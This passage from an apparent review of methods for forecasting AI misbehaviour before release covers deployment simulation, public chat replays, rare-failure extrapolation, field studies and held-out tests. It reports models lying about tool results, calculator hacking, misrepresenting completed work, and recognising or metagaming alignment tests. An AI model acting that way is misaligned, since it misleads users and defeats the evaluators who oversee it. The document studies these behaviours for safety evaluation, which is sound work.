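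Even without further training, the role that harmful text plays in a prompt can also affect how a model behaves. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful answers into prompts either as examples of how to respond or as documents to consult. The examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by about 30 percentage points more than the documents did. This fits the idea that a model treats examples as evidence about how it should behave, though ordinary instruction-following could explain it too. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no difference.

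The explanations may therefore be partly compatible. The harmful behaviour could come from characters learned in pre-training, while similarity to the fine-tuning data affects where it appears. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes.

### What an evaluator has to know

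If a model is harmless in ordinary conversation but harmful when a prompt resembles code, its behaviour depends on context, as the case-by-case view expects. But the harm still follows a general rule if one measurable quantity, how closely the prompt resembles code, predicts where it appears.

Distance doesn't predict the effect of every change to a question, though. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the eight original questions, which barely affected their meaning. Yet the average harmfulness of the answers differed by 51 to 74 points, depending on the model, between the versions of each question that produced the most and least harmful answers. Distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations of −0.06 to −0.12, and did little better for paraphrases.

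A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores for the 822 earlier prompts worked better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. However, a developer could not use it to forecast behavior before training, because fitting it requires measuring the trained model on many prompts. This would still take less work than testing every prompt.

Distance also ranks prompts but doesn't give the rate of harm. In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the average change across behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The two newest models changed least, although Qwen may have changed so little because the training method reached too little of its unusual network. A developer would therefore have to measure harm at a few distances in each new model before using distance to estimate harm at others.

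To calculate distance, an evaluator needs the training prompts and access to the model's activations before training. The prompts must include their formatting and any inoculation instructions, because these can become cues. The evaluator should also keep the prompts from harmless examples, since context confusion starts with them.

The evaluator also has to know which examples belong together. Suppose 80% of the training prompts are ordinary chat at (0, 5) and 20% are requests for code, answered insecurely, at (5, 0). The average of all the prompts is (1, 4), at a cosine distance of 0.03 from ordinary chat and 0.76 from code. An evaluator who measured from this average would rate ordinary chat as the greatest risk and the prompts most likely to cause harm as safe. Measuring from the code examples alone would correct this, but an outside evaluator who sees only the finished model can't separate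 them. Dubiński and colleagues also think that someone who doesn't know the harmful data is unlikely to guess its cues.

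## Measuring case by case: replayed conversations and field studies

A developer who can't guess which cues will bring out bad behaviour can still test a new model on messages real users have written. The developer doesn't need a theory of why the model behaves as it does, but future conversations must resemble past ones, and the model must run in the test as it will in the product.

### Replaying old conversations

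OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Freeze the graders' instructions and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. This rate is the forecast.
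5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, if the graders find 20 cases of harassment in 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Because the messages come from real traffic, each kind of user and task appears in its actual proportion without the developer having to list them. The forecast is a single rate for all the traffic, so it can hide large differences between users.

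The method simulates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, so the study provides little evidence about those uses. The graders looked for 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about what a tool had returned.

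### Forecasts and outcomes

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

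Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they couldn't indicate a direction of change. Without these three cases, the simulation gets 9 of 10 right and the difficult prompts get 7 of 10. With smaller changes included, the scores are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27. The simulation still does better, but by less than in the headline figures.

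Forecasting the rate itself is harder. To get the direction, the researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so any error that affected both equally cancelled out. An error in the rate has nothing to cancel it. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
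| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was nearly exact for the first two behaviours but 21 times too low for calculator hacking. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

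The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale, is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

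The formal comparison also showed no significant advantage for the simulation over assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gave the most weight to common behaviours, and the simulation's poor predictions of fabricated facts almost exactly offset its good predictions of lying about tools.

The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first figure because large changes matter most to a developer. However, selecting the behaviours that changed guarantees that the assumption of no change will do badly, and a developer can't select them before the release. A case such as lying about tools is a better argument for the simulation, because the rate more than tripled and nobody could have learned this from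 the previous model's record.

The forecasts' history is another reason for caution. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They replaced it on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, because they had made the simulation more realistic. The first set did not significantly outperform the difficult prompts (p = 0.13), but the second did (p = 0.006). The researchers then found errors in the comparison figures, and correcting them gave p = 0.047. They say this last result doesn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

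The search for new misbehaviour had one success, also in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replaying old GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before the release, even though GPT-5's replies didn't contain it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed, or because the model runs differently in the simulation than in the product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. The model and the conversations are the same, so any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real replies must come from the simulation or from chance.

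Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use, 10 times when the new model replays its own conversations, and 15 times when it replays the old model's. The replay environment lowers the estimate by a factor of three, and using the old model's conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. The two errors partly cancel, leaving a forecast that is half the real rate.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Without that source of error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. Tools make this kind of mismatch more likely. For example, a simulated browser that responds differently from the real one can change how often the model uses it for calculator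 hacking.

This favors the method, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will write. But the small effect of changing conversations was measured on successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. If a developer adds a tool that lets the model make purchases, last month's conversations will contain no requests to buy anything. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after such a change.

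Usage also shifts while a model stays in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to its instructions rather than from users. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to cover more situations, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

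### Replaying the work of agents

An agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and the tools' results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

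At first, when another model was asked which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions, which a realistic appearance alone would not guarantee.

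Companies that build on other developers' models can use a less ambitious version. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before changing them. The simulations use made-up responses from tools that would otherwise alter a customer's records. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls. Nubank uses them to screen out bad versions, which they can do without accurately predicting how often any behavior occurs. It still relies on live tests to decide what to deploy.

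### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat is a set of 1 million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours with those in real use.

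The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

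These results are better than one might expect from such old data. About two thirds of the conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, but GPT-5.1 still engaged in calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real rate. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to learn roughly which failures are common, but not to check a claim that a rate has fallen by half.

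The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with tools or longer tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little of this kind of use, so large errors are to be expected if behaviour depends heavily on the setting.

A model's chain of thought helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outside auditors also can't usually read it. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

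Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented, high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

The close match may mean that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, as believers in a general alignment factor would expect. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as invented facts and poor handling of uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model may have judged other OpenAI models too favourably.

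### Models that recognise tests

Real conversations are also less likely than invented ones to trigger evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use, and asking more questions of the same kind won't correct the error.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed completed conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. They searched the original chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested for alignment. They also searched it for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or scoring the model.

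| Source of the conversations | Classed as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each traditional test as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

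The first column shows that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use when someone asks. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about this during the test, let alone that its behaviour changed. On SWE-Bench, it never mentioned an alignment test. Even the 26.80% for scheming comes almost entirely from one test, "Sabotage safety eval", while 8 of the other 14 tests in that group produced no mentions. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the true rates of recognition could be higher.

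Metagaming is more worrying because it was common in both kinds of alignment test. It also seemed to influence GPT-5.2's decisions far more in those tests than in simulated or real use, though this is based on another model's assessment of GPT-5.2's reasoning. A direct test would be to remove the clues from an invented scenario and check whether the misbehaviour became more common.

### Failures too rare to sample

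Replaying conversations can't measure what almost never happens. If a failure occurs in a fraction q of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent conversations is

1 − (1 − q)^N

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, and a developer would need to simulate about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it. A product that handles 1 billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

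One way round this is to measure how close the model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability, their term for the probability that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour. A prompt that gets a refusal nearly every time might still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and such small probabilities are informative even when every answer in the test was safe.

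The riskiest prompt among 1,000 will usually be riskier than the riskiest among 100. Jones and colleagues found that this growth in risk often follows a rule. If one prompt in n has an elicitation probability above p, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by roughly the same fraction.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold drop in frequency, it will be about 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, giving probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could forecast that a deployment with 100,000 would include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

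In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the forecast for any larger number of prompts. The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test data and the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use.

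They tested it mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, sent to versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of conditions, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

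Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes a single pass through the model, but a model could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and looked for key terms. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Many slightly risky prompts can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Looking only for prompts that reliably cause harm would miss this risk.

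Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond the test data, and they didn't study what happens when users change their prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, and got less favourable results. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all 11 models tested.

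They name both assumptions as possible causes. The line may bend upwards, or users may send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 is written in a dialect that confuses the model's safety training. A test of 250 prompts will almost certainly include none, and the scores of the other prompts may contain no trace of the problem. If so, no method of extending the line can predict it, because the data don't contain the information needed. This is the strongest form of the case-by-case view's second premise.

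Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, forecast the worst scores in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. They block changes that would make any prompt riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of forecasts on new prompts by a factor of about 60. For one small model on the toxic prompts, the median factor was only 3.3. If the approach works on large models, developers could build in predictability, but only for the worst scores on the kinds of prompt they thought to include in training.

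Other researchers make rare failures more frequent and then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from an altered, less safe version of the model. If the altered version is 100 times as likely as the original to give an answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of one. Estimating how often one prompt leads to harm then takes fewer samples, but researchers still need to know how often users send that prompt.

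In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. To find prompts that produce extremely long answers, they might keep the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, generate similar prompts, and keep the top 10% again. If 30% of the next set pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. As few as 200 prompts can be enough. However, the prompts come from a mathematical procedure that strings tokens together, and Eshra and colleagues say the resulting probabilities are not estimates of what will happen in real use.

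### Field studies

All these methods judge what the model writes, but some people want to know its effects, such as whether a false statement misleads anyone. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that a manager can learn little from a figure such as an 11% rate of invented facts, because the harm depends on whether employees notice the errors, correct them or pass them on. They use Waters's term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt or abandon a tool. They want to measure this variety, which most tests remove as noise.

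A replayed conversation keeps the user's side fixed, so it can't show how people would respond to the new model or what effects would build up over months. For example, OpenAI's "emotional reliance" behaviour covers replies that encourage unhealthy dependence, but a user could come to depend on an assistant without ever receiving such a reply.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, set out how an organisation could study such effects. The name stands for six stages: contextualize, identify, represent, compare, learn and extend. Their example is a school that is considering a chatbot:

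1. Teachers, school leaders and families say what concerns them, such as teachers and students relying too heavily on the chatbot.
2. Evaluators turn the concern into something they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks a quiz that the chatbot has written.
3. Teachers from different schools, with different levels of experience, use the chatbot in realistic trials. Automated tests of the same situations can run alongside.
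4. Evaluators compare the trials with the automated tests and connect both to the original concern.
5. They explain the findings to the people who have to decide.
6. Schools continue to monitor use, because teaching methods, students and the chatbot will all change.

Schwartz and Waters describe a shared facility for such work, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Panels of thousands of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial systems and report what they did, including when they gave up. Scripted conversations would cover the same tasks. If the scripted conversations succeed where people fail, the difference shows how much the automated test missed.

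A developer can replay 100,000 conversations without recruiting anyone, but a field study needs participants, consent, training and people who understand the workplace or school. Schwartz and colleagues accept that field studies are slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many organisations couldn't run them alone. The slowness is a problem because models change quickly. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.2 begin only a month after those for GPT-5.1, so a model could easily be replaced before a study lasting one school term ends.

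There is also no evidence yet that field studies predict behaviour better. *CIRCLE* argues that measuring outcomes people care about should predict more reliably how a deployment will go, but its school example is an illustration and the paper reports no forecasts. *Real-World AI Evaluation* mostly describes infrastructure that FRAME is still developing. It also cites a study of one workplace where generative AI gave employees more tasks and more fragmented work instead of freeing up time. That study shows that ability tests can miss something important, but not that a field study in one workplace would predict the result in another.

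A panel also differs from real use, because participants know they are in a study and FRAME plans to replace dangerous or sensitive situations with safer tasks that resemble them. Deployment simulation has faults too, but it starts from what people wrote when nobody had asked them to test anything.

These proposals still require generalising. FRAME would collect its results into summaries that let organisations compare systems without building their own tests. A school district that used such a summary would be assuming that its teachers behave enough like the panel for the results to apply to them.

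## Tests that distinguish the two views

Defenders of both views can explain away almost any single result. Someone who holds the few-mechanism view can respond to a failed forecast by proposing another mechanism, and someone who holds the case-by-case view can say that a forecast succeeded because the new case happened to resemble the old ones. Four tests would make this harder. Researchers can forecast behaviour for users and settings they left out, count how many factors a good forecast needs, change a supposed mechanism and see how behaviour changes, and have an independent team look for exceptions.

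### Forecasts fixed in advance and simple baselines

Researchers can make any of these tests succeed by adjusting the forecast after seeing the outcome, so they should fix the forecasts, the grader's instructions and the pass mark beforehand. Even small revisions matter. For example, OpenAI's comparison for GPT-5.4 became significant only after the researchers replaced their first registered forecasts.

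*Strangers to Themselves*, for example, tuned each forecasting method on one part of the data, froze it, and scored its forecasts on another part. It excluded one evaluation, on harmful actions by agents, from the tuning. For that evaluation, each method used the options that had worked best on the other eight.

A forecast also needs a simple rival, or baseline. A useful comparison is

share of squared error removed = 1 − (forecast's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

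Suppose a forecast is typically off by 8 percentage points. If using the overall average rate as the baseline gives an error of 12 points, the forecast removes 1 − 64/144 = 56% of the squared error. But if reusing each cell's rate under the previous model gives an error of 8.5 points, the forecast removes only 1 − 64/72.25 = 11%. Most of its apparent success would come from rates having changed little between the two models.

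Baselines can also show what information a forecast is based on. *Strangers to Themselves* asked each model to predict its own behaviour, and separately asked it about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has information specific to itself, it should do better on the question about itself.

### Leaving out users and settings

Suppose researchers sort a product's users into 20 kinds and its uses into 15 settings, which makes 300 combinations. They run 200 conversations for each combination and count how often the system refuses. The simplest forecast adds a user effect and a setting effect to the overall average. It needs 34 numbers: the average, 19 differences between kinds of user, and 14 differences between settings. The researchers estimate these numbers from 100 randomly chosen combinations and forecast the refusal rate in the other 200.

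Researchers have to allow for chance before they interpret the errors. If the true rate in a cell is 10%, the rate measured in 200 conversations typically misses it by √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so even a perfect forecast would appear to be off by that much. The squares of independent errors add, so if the observed error is 8 points, √(8² − 2.1²) = 7.7 points remain unexplained.

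Interactions account for most of the 7.7 points, but some of it comes from estimation error. The 100 cells include only about five for each kind of user, so one odd cell distorts the estimated effect for that kind of user and every forecast that relies on it. Under rough assumptions, this distortion produces a quarter to a third of the squared error, which leaves 6 to 7 points due to interactions.

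Choosing the cells at random also makes the task easier than most real forecasts. On average, 6 or 7 of each setting's 20 cells are among the 100, so the researchers can estimate how that setting affects refusals. If they leave out a whole setting, they have no such estimate and can only assume that the setting is average. If setting effects typically differ from the average by 9 points, the error for the missing setting will be between 11 and 12 points, hardly better than the 12 points from using the overall average for every cell. A developer launching a new product faces this harder problem, because nobody has used the product yet.

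The hardest version leaves out users and settings together. For example, the researchers could set aside 4 kinds of user and 3 settings, fit the forecast on the remaining 16 × 12 = 192 cells, and score it on the 12 cells where both the user and the setting are new. Doing this 25 times, with a different pairing of user group and setting group each time, would cover all 300 cells.

A forecast for a new setting can use only features that researchers can know without running the system there, such as whether the product has a browser or how long its conversations usually are. The few-mechanism view predicts that a few such features will remove most of the error, even when both the user and the setting are new. The case-by-case view predicts that the forecast will do little better than the overall average when both are new, however well it did on randomly chosen cells.

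This test can mislead if a setting the researchers leave out closely resembles one they keep. If two customer-service products have nearly the same instructions, the researchers should keep both or leave both out. The number of cells can also give false confidence. The 300 cells contain only 15 settings, so the researchers have only 15 chances to check whether a browser matters, and with so few settings an irrelevant feature can easily seem to predict behavior.

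### Predicting success from a question's demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predicted whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly, and measured how much harder this was for whole groups than for random cases. The figures below come from this 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

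The researchers wrote 18 scales for what a question requires, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding what other people think. A language model then rated 16,108 questions on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. For example, one puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each question also has a nineteenth rating for how hard it is to guess the answer. Guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions.

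These ratings can explain a failure as well as predict it. If a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. To make their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each model's past results.

They compared it with two other forecasters. One was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. The other was a random forest that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the words. Each score below is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does a forecaster that uses only the model's average accuracy, because that average is the same for every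 question.

| What the researchers left out | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Testing on random questions barely distinguished the demand ratings, the fine-tuned Llama and the embeddings, and the demand ratings did no better than the Llama. They did better only when the researchers left out whole tasks or benchmarks. When the test changed from random questions to whole benchmarks, the demand ratings lost about 27% of their advantage over guessing, the fine-tuned Llama lost 44%, and the embeddings became slightly worse than guessing.

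The demand-based forecasts also gave fairly accurate probabilities. Their predicted chance of success differed from the actual frequency by an average of about 1 percentage point for random questions and 4 for whole benchmarks. For the fine-tuned Llama, the average gaps were 4 and 12 points.

The results support the few-mechanism view, but the scores for some models still fell substantially when whole benchmarks were new. The score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 to 0.826, while the score for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of varied and very difficult questions, since their 63 tasks came from only 20 benchmarks, many of which made quite different demands. If they are right, more such questions would narrow the gap. A gap that persisted would mean that the 19 numbers leave out some of what makes a benchmark hard.

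Part of the success also comes from the form of the questions. Besides ability and knowledge, the researchers expected much of the predictability to come from how unusual a question is, how much material it contains and how easy its answer is to guess. These causes are measurable, but they may not help predict flattery or deception. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of the paper's co-authors, describes an extension to propensities (what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do) as future work.

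### Other studies that left out whole groups

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies behaviours closer to those that worry developers. The researchers fitted a straight line between the rates of a behaviour in two domains and tested it on models they had left out. They still had to measure each of those models in one domain to predict its rate in the other. For unsafe responses, the line's squared error was typically 67% lower (the median of 50 tests) than the error from predicting the average rate of those models.

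This baseline is hard to beat because it uses an average that a forecaster can't know in advance. The forecast did worse than the baseline in 7 of the 50 tests. The score can be very low when the new models hardly differ, because the average is almost right for all of them. Over all 90 tests, including those on sycophancy, 80% of the forecasts removed more than half of the squared error and 36% removed more than nine tenths. The researchers also ran a version that left out whole model families, so that neither size of Qwen2.5 could help predict the other.

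A trained language model can also make the forecast, instead of a formula. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained such a forecaster on three parts of a fact-checking dataset and tested it on a fourth, which contained numerical questions. The forecaster predicted another model's behaviour better than two frontier models did. For entirely different datasets, the paper also reported results after up to about 600 further training steps on the new dataset. Those results show how quickly the forecaster can adapt, but a developer would first have to measure some behaviour in the new setting to get them.

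Smolin and Wilder ran a stricter test with their hidden number z, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief. They presented the same decisions in three forms. The model had to act if a probability exceeded a threshold, weigh the penalties for two kinds of mistake, or decide whether to accept a bet. For instance, a threshold of 20% is equivalent to a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. They fitted the relationship between z and the model's decisions on two domains and two of the three forms, then tested it on the remaining domain and form.

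For the most capable of the nine models, the forecasts still put pairs of outcomes in the right order almost every time and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Some weaker models were less willing to act when the decision was a bet, even though the odds were equivalent.

Inferring z from all the other answers predicted decisions better than guessing did. For the best models, asking for one probability gave over 90% of that improvement. This supports the idea that a single number underlies the decisions, and a developer could measure it with one question.

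However, the number depends partly on the conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which reasoning they had generated. Forecasts usually improved when the answers used to infer z came after the same reasoning as the decision. The researchers also dropped cases with any answer they couldn't parse, which left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If the model behaves less consistently in such cases, dropping them makes it look more predictable.

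No published study seems to leave out whole groups of users and whole settings at the same time. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* left out models, and Smolin and Wilder left out domains and forms of question. The 60,000 conversations in the worked example would be far fewer than the 1.3 million that OpenAI analysed for its simulations. It would be harder to find 20 kinds of real user who all use the product in 15 settings, and invented users can easily be caricatures.

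### Counting the factors

If a few mechanisms produce most behaviour, forecasts should improve quickly as researchers add the first factors and then stop improving. If each cell has its own peculiarities, new factors should keep improving the fit to the cells already measured but do little to improve predictions for others.

Factors can describe interactions as well as steady effects. The simplest way is to give each kind of user a sensitivity, u, and each setting a strength, v:

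rate = average + user effect + setting effect + u × v + remainder

GPT-3.5's refusals of political requests illustrate this. If conservative users have a sensitivity of +1 and liberal users −1, and right-leaning requests have a strength of −15 points and left-leaning ones +15, then the product of sensitivity and strength lowers the refusal rate by 15 points when the request matches the user's politics and raises it by 15 when it doesn't. A moderate conservative might have a sensitivity of 0.4, so the shift would be 6 points.

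Statisticians call this a low-rank model, because a few lists of numbers replace a table of interactions. In the example with 300 cells, a separate interaction for every cell would require 19 × 14 = 266 numbers. One factor uses 20 sensitivities and 15 strengths, but three of these 35 numbers are redundant. Two only repeat the ordinary user and setting effects, and the third is redundant because doubling every sensitivity while halving every strength leaves the predictions unchanged. The factor therefore adds 32 numbers to the original 34, and a second factor would add 30 more.

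Here are the errors that researchers might find for two imaginary systems, C and D, when they fit each forecast on 100 cells and test it on the other 200:

| Forecast | Numbers to estimate | Error, System C | Error, System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 1 | 12 points | 12 points |
| User and setting effects | 34 | 8 points | 8 points |
| With one interaction factor | 66 | 4 points | 11 points |

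For System C, the factor removes most of the error left by the user and setting effects, as the few-mechanism view predicts. For System D, it makes the forecast worse. The interactions have no common pattern, so the model fits peculiarities of the 100 cells and wrongly applies them to the rest.

The count can mislead when there is too little data. With two interaction factors, the model has 96 numbers to estimate from 100 cells, so its forecasts will be poor even if both factors are real. The error would then stop falling because the researchers had too few cells, not because the behaviour was simple. They should repeat the analysis with more cells and check whether adding factors then reduces the error.

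A model that uses a single number can still be complex. Smolin and Wilder point out that the number can encode any behaviour if the rule that turns it into actions is flexible enough. For example, the digits of one long decimal could list the answers to a thousand questions. They therefore required a higher z to make a "yes" more likely in every decision. Allowing more flexible curves or adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the forecasts in any of the 27 combinations of AI model and domain.

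A few factors were also enough in other studies. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the 19 demands predicted success about as well as all of them. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a low-rank model to the scores of hundreds of language models on 12 benchmarks. Each language model has a few hidden skills, which depend on its family, its size and the amount of training data, and each benchmark draws on these skills to a different degree. They found that separate skills described the scores better than a single overall trend. But a new family's effect on these skills is unknown until someone tests one of its models.

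Even when a few factors predict behavior well on average, some forecasts can be far off. If the forecasts for 290 cells are off by 2 points and those for another 10 are off by 30, the root-mean-square error is only 5.8 points, but a developer may care most about those 10 cells.

### Instructions that compete with one another

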